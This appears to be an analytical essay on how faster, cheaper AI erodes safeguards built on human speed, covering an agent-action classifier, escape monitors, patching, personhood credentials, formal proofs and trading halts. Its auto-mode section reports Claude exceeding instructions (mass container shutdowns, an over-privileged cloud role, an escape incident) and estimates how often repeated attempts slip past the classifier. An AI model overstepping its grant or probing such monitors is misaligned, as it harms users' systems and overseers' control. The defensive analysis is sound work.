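People can write rules in advance and have software apply them instead of judging every action themselves. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for most individual and small-team plans in August 2026, works this way. It lets harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead. A classifier checks riskier actions with a quick yes-or-no filter, then reasons more slowly about anything the filter flags. Users can specify which outside systems to trust and which kinds of action to block.

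When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. Anthropic reports that the full process blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by its employees.

For the team with 1,200 actions an hour, that comes to about five false alarms. A reviewer could spend 30 seconds on each and finish in under three minutes. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would produce 102 false alarms an hour, about as many as the team can judge in the time it has. The second stage therefore makes the workload manageable. The classifier also gets faster and cheaper along with the agents it checks, while human reviewers don't.

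Anthropic gives examples of blocked actions from within the company. Claude once tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers, the units that run programs on a computing cluster, and to delete jobs in a way that would have stopped training on hundreds of processors. Another time, an employee asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

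Since the July incidents, Anthropic has used similar software in its cybersecurity tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic checked its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the new live monitors caught such behavior reliably. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents. A new monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

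### Moving trust to another model

Critics can object that this only moves trust from one model to another. Auto mode's classifier runs on a Claude model, so whatever leads the agent to misjudge a situation might also mislead the classifier.

The error rates partly support this objection. In an early test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A careful colleague might be better at understanding what a user meant.

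Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, tried harder attacks designed to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. At 7%, if misses were independent, an agent that kept trying dangerous actions would have a 20% chance of getting one past the classifier within three attempts and a 52% chance within ten. The rule that hands control to a person after three blocks in a row stops the agent before its chances rise that far.

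After Minab, the US military's Middle East command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second model could help by detecting that a picture is ten years old. But if it uses the same outdated records as the first model, it will probably repeat the first model's mistake. There is also little reason to assume that adding AI makes targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm to civilians in Somalia.

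People can become the bottleneck again if every alarm needs a human ruling. In spring 2026, Anthropic was using automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, the practice tasks that models learn from. People had to judge each flagged environment, and problems piled up faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic reports that reviewers also wrongly dismissed some real flaws as false alarms. The company eventually froze all environment changes for about a month so staff could catch up. In terms of the formula, it reduced A because it could not raise N or r fast enough.

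The strongest reply to the objection is that the realistic alternative is review by tired people. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison isn't a fair experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the results. But the study with paid testers found a much larger gap in the same direction.

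People can also test a classifier far more thoroughly than they can test a colleague. A company can run thousands of known dangerous actions through it overnight and have another developer's model check the same actions. It can also occasionally insert a harmless fake into its own employees' approval prompts, as Anthropic did with the testers, to check whether employees still read them.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves rather than rely on the classifier. If one in 100 of the coding team's actions is such a change, a person would need to review 12 an hour, and the 50 minutes the team can spare would allow about four minutes for each.

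## What the cases share, when each expires and what replaces it

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on how a machine compares with a human speed, cost or capacity that hardly changes, such as how long the slowest visitor needs for a puzzle, what an hour of a fraudster's work costs, or how many commands a reviewer can read carefully. Designers can't change the human side much, so most of the change in a safeguard's margin comes from attackers' tools.

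The table splits a case into two rows when its parts fail at different times. Safeguards in bold have expired, and a dagger marks those that faster AI alone doesn't end.

| Safeguard | What it assumes | Latest margin | What erodes it | Expiry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary timed puzzle | A model needs more than two minutes | 0.1 to 0.8 | Output speed, success rate | **Expired by 2025** | High |
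| Puzzle designed against agents † | AI costs more than a human solver | 39 to 150 | Success rate, price | Autumn 2027 to spring 2029 | Low |
| Listening for lag on a call | Faking a voice adds over a second | 0.08 to 0.2 | Processing speed | **Expired in the early 2020s** | High |
| Cap on failed logins † | Every guess goes through the server | Does not apply | Neither speed nor price | No date | High |
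| Hourly cap per account † | Accounts cost more than they earn | 0.01 to 0.2 | Cheap identities | **Expired by 2025** | Medium |
| Cost of targeted fraud † | Researching targets costs more than victims yield | 0.4 | Price | **Expired by late 2024** | Medium |
| 14 days to patch, against an attacker who starts from the fix | Writing an exploit takes weeks | 0.002 | Success rate, price | **Expired by February 2026** | Medium |
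| 14 days to patch, against the median first attack | Attackers are slow to act | 5.7 | Attackers' speed | Late 2027 to 2032 | Low |
| Human incident response | Staff react before an intruder spreads | 0.6 to 1.7 | Intruders' speed | **Expired between summer 2024 and summer 2026** | Low |
| Human approval of agents' actions | People judge as fast as agents propose | 0.03 to 6 | Volume, driven by price and output speed | **Expired for four agents per person**; late 2026 to mid-2028 for one | Medium |

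Confidence is high where someone timed the attack directly, as with voice converters, and low where a date depends on two data points or one model's score. The later patching date is late 2027 if the delay before attacks shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, and 2032 if it shrinks by a factor of 1.3. The mid-2028 date for human approval assumes that the reviewer has no other work and that the number of actions triples every year.

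### Sudden, gradual and hidden failures

A deadline can stop working overnight when a faster AI service appears. When OpenAI previewed its Ultrafast mode in August 2026, the margin of the quickest attempts at the new puzzles fell from 8 to about 1, although the websites had not changed. The spread in speed between services on a single day is a better guide to such jumps than a trend line. For Kimi K2.6, the fastest service was 23 times as fast as the median one, so a deadline tested on the median service needs a margin of about 23.

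Price barriers usually fail one target at a time. If identifying an anonymous account costs $4, the barrier still protects someone whose name is worth 40 cents to a spammer. If prices fall tenfold a year, that protection lasts only one more year. A jump in the success rate is the exception, because it cuts the cost for every target at once.

Human review can fail without anyone noticing. As the number of actions rises, reviewers properly consider a smaller share of them, but every action still has an approval attached and no log records that share. This failure is also the easiest to reverse, because a company can quickly reduce the number of agents it runs, whereas it can't make attackers use slower ones. Incident responders can't reduce their workload this way, since attackers decide how many alerts they face.

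### If prices fall more slowly

The expiry formula divides by the logarithm of the yearly rate, so changing that rate from 10-fold to 3-fold multiplies every remaining wait by ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1. The next table applies this to the price barriers that still hold, counting from early 2026. The last two rows show when the cost of trying to identify an anonymous account would fall from between $1 and $4 to five cents, the cost of a phishing email.

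| Price barrier | Margin | Falls 10-fold a year | 5-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles, lower cost estimate | 39 | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| New puzzles, higher cost estimate | 150 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2030 |
| Identifying an account, from $1 | 20 | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Identifying an account, from $4 | 80 | Early 2028 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |

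If prices fall 3-fold a year instead of 10-fold, these dates will come 1.4 to 2.4 years later. The slower decline would not restore any safeguard that has already expired.

The rate is more uncertain than the choice between 3 and 10 suggests. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms alone cut prices 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Multiplying by the 1.3-fold yearly gain from hardware gives a total decline of about 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 2.0 to 8.8. At those rates, the puzzles' 39-fold margin would last between 1.7 and 5.3 years, so they could fail anywhere from late 2027 to mid-2031. The 3.22 estimate uses only open-weight models and one benchmark.

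List prices suggest a similar rate. Du found that the median price fell about 3.9-fold a year, from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents three years later, though the models on sale changed over that time.

Attacks that always need the newest model are an exception. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running frontier models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Few of the attacks in the table always need the newest model. A sign-up puzzle, for example, doesn't get harder unless somebody redesigns it.

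### Waits, caps and keys

A replacement doesn't depend on AI being slow if the attacker's speed and budget drop out of the calculation. A delay that the server enforces on everyone meets this test. Take a bank that holds every first payment to a new recipient for 24 hours and alerts the account's owner. An attacker who gets into the account in one second still has to wait the full day. If owners look at their alerts every six hours on average, at random times, the chance that one sees the alert within T hours is

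1 − e^(−T / 6)

That comes to 98% for a 24-hour hold but only 15% for a one-hour hold. The hold is useless if the alert goes to an email account that the attacker also controls, or if a fraudster has talked the owner into making the payment. It also delays legitimate urgent payments, such as for a car bought on a Saturday. Banks can delay fewer of these by holding only large payments.

A cap on amounts limits the loss itself. If an account can send at most $2,000 a day, a thief can take at most $2,000 a day until someone notices. Caps also make attacks less profitable. GPT-5's successful attacks on smart contracts cost $1,738 each and earned $1,847. If each contract had released at most $500 before its owner could freeze it, the margin (cost divided by earnings) would have been about 3.5 instead of 0.94.

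The cap has to apply to something the attacker can't multiply. A limit on how much money can leave the victim's account works, because the attacker can't open a second account with the victim's money in it. A per-sender limit fails the same way the hourly caps do, because an attacker can buy more senders.

A key tied to a device can replace a login password. The server sends a random number, a phone or small USB device signs it with a secret key that never leaves the device, and the server checks the signature. The signed message includes the website's address, so a fake site that collects the signature can't use it on the real one. A convincing phishing email then gets the attacker much less, because the victim has no password to type. Even a very fast attacker can't feasibly guess the key, unless someone finds a mathematical shortcut.

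The weak point is recovery after someone loses their device. If a help desk issues a new key after a phone call, an attacker can call with a cloned voice, and the company again depends on an employee to recognize that the voice is fake. An attacker can also wait until the owner has logged in and then steal the access token stored in the browser.

### Proving that someone is a person

Device keys show that the same device has come back, but not that its owner has only one account. An attacker with many accounts can get around hourly caps, and personhood credentials are meant to make extra accounts hard to get. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't enrolled before and gives them a digital credential, and websites can then allow one account per credential. *Personhood credentials* (2024) argues that CAPTCHAs are inadequate against sophisticated AI and that strict identity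 checks reveal too much for many purposes. Tobin South, a co-author, told MIT News that the credentials let people prove they are human "without revealing anything else" about their identity.

This is possible because the website receives a mathematical proof that the visitor holds a valid credential, without having to see the credential itself. Ideally, it also receives a label for the visitor that is different on every website, so that two websites can't match their records. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) aims to give such schemes a rigorous basis, with optional proof of attributes such as age.

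Faster AI doesn't help anyone get a second credential, but people can rent theirs out. In the earlier example of an hourly cap, an account was worth $24 to an attacker over ten days. If someone rented out their credential for $5, the margin would be about 0.2, no better than with a Japanese phone number. But a ban on a credential lasts, because its owner can't enroll again. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to other accounts. With one credential per person, the operators would have had to find thousands of new people after each round of bans. A credential also can't show who is acting, because its owner can hand it to an AI agent.

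People give up privacy mainly at enrollment, when the issuer has to recognize those who have already joined. World, run by the company Tools for Humanity, does this by scanning irises. It reported nearly 18 million verified people in April 2026, according to Proof of Talk, which notes that nobody has audited the figure. That is about 0.2% of the world's population. Of the three kinds of system that Proof of Talk compares, only biometric enrollment has drawn sustained enforcement by regulators. Someone whose iris data leaks can't replace the iris as they would a password. And if most websites came to require a credential, an issuer could shut somebody out of much of the internet by refusing them one.

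### Machine-checked proofs

Defenders have to race to install updates because software has flaws that attackers can find. A mathematical proof that software has no flaws of a certain kind removes the need for updates that fix that kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

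Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. A test that tried a million inputs a second for a year would cover about 30 trillion, a negligible share of the possible files. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a claim that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them, so nobody has to trust Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude also patched bugs it found.

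Even a model a thousand times as fast doesn't help an attacker break a property that holds for every input. But the guarantee covers only 239 entry points, in single-threaded programs running on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor much less common in servers than x86. Proofs for x86 are starting to appear. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents one that covers the whole run of an ordinary x86 program under Linux.

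The software underneath a proven program can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a buffer overflow (a memory error) in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. People also have to choose the right property to prove, since a payment program proven not to crash can still pay the wrong person. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions.

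Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may eventually stop depending on who patches fastest. Galois works in formal verification, so it has an interest in that view. But that change seems realistic for libraries that read files or decode messages, where most dangerous flaws are memory errors. It is further off for large systems whose correct behavior nobody has written down.

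### What stock markets did

Stock markets faced automated systems too fast for human supervision well before AI agents existed. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, an American firm that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, made a mistake while installing new code. The mistake reactivated an old, defective function still in its order router. As a result, the router couldn't recognize when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, the router sent more than 4 million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading on August 1 while trying to fill 212.

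That is about 1,500 orders a second. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, and the company later merged with a rival.

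People had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the firm would have lost roughly $100 million in the time an attentive employee took to understand the problem, even if that was only ten minutes.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 and in effect from 2011, already required something faster. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, brokers need controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset limits on credit and capital. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those coming in, which could have caught the fault almost immediately. It also hadn't linked the account that received the trades to its automatic limits on total exposure.

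A limit on total exposure would have helped too. If Knight's positions and losses grew evenly over the 45 minutes, a $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with a loss of around $14 million. Managers would have set the limit in advance, so software could have enforced it as fast as the router sent orders.

Regulators also introduced trading halts. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of five-minute pauses in a single stock after its price moved sharply within five minutes, at first only for stocks in the S&P 500 index. In May 2012 it approved Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), along with revised rules for halting the whole market. NYSE's *LULD Plan* describes a system that blocks trades outside a set price band and pauses trading when there is a real reason for the price to move further. The pause gives people time to think, and a faster trading program can't skip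 it.

Price bands stop trades at absurd prices by design, but they don't limit how much one firm can lose across 154 stocks when each stock's price moves only modestly. It is harder to tell how many disasters the order checks have prevented, because blocked orders rarely become public.

The halts themselves caused problems on August 24, 2015. Prices fell steeply at the opening and triggered many pauses, often in exchange-traded products, which hold a basket of assets and trade like a single stock. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that some traded far below the value of their holdings. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy) attributes the pauses in these funds to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of traders willing to take the other side. SEC chair Mary Jo White later said that traders need an orderly market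 in a fund's holdings to value the fund, according to Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016). Regulators planned to adjust the halt mechanism.

The same can happen when a company automates its defenses. If software isolates the server that handles logins, every system that relies on it also stops. But the order checks also work well for AI agents. An agent asked to tidy one folder has no reason to issue 10,000 deletions, and software can compare the number of deletions with the size of the task without understanding either. A company can also limit how many machines an agent may shut down in an hour. Such a limit would have restricted Claude's attempt to stop processes in about 2,000 containers, even if a classifier had misjudged the request.

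### When cheaper AI helps defenders more

Falling prices also let defenders check things they used to sample or ignore. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, reading a 1,000-token email and giving a 20-token verdict costs about 0.011 cents. A company whose staff receive 100,000 emails a day could check all of them for about $11 a day.

False alarms cost more than the tokens. If the model wrongly flags one honest email in 1,000 and an employee spends a minute checking each, that adds $58 a day at the average US wage, compared with about $11 for tokens. A tenfold fall in token prices would cut the total only from $69 to $59. Once false alarms make up most of the cost, defenders gain more from a more accurate model than from a cheaper one.

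Such a filter can offset the attacker's savings. In the earlier fraud example, automated emails cost five cents each, or $50 per victim, and each victim yielded $136, so the margin (cost divided by yield) was 0.37. A filter that stops 97% of the emails, the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged in 2024, raises the cost per victim 33-fold and the margin to about 12.

The attacker's model fees will keep falling, but one of the five cents pays for web domains. Even if AI were free, an attacker would spend $10 per victim without the filter and about $330 with it, which is more than the $136 earned from each victim. The filter would have to catch at least 93% of the emails to keep attacks on everybody unprofitable. It would have to catch more if the attacker picked better targets or earned more from each victim.

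Attackers can also buy the same model and rewrite each email until it passes. If that reduced the catch rate to 80%, the cost per victim would drop to $50 and the attacks would be profitable again. Defenders do better when they use information the attacker lacks. For example, a bank knows which suppliers a customer has been paying for ten years and at what time of the month. An attacker can't test emails against those records without stealing them, so a cheap model that reads every transaction is probably harder to fool than one that reads only the message.

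Defenders benefit less from finding more software flaws because patching lags behind. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 (12%). Money can relieve some of the shortage of patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which would come to about $7,900 for each reported flaw without a known patch.

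Checking all code is also still expensive. A writer at SemiAnalysis spent more than $10,000 in a few hours on AI agents that read code for bugs. On average, the bugs they found were less serious than the ones an AI-written fuzz tester found for far less money. The same reading will cost about $1,000 in a year if prices fall tenfold, or about $3,300 if they fall threefold. Attackers will pay the lower price too, and they can use a flaw the day they find it, while a defender's users aren't protected until they install the fix.
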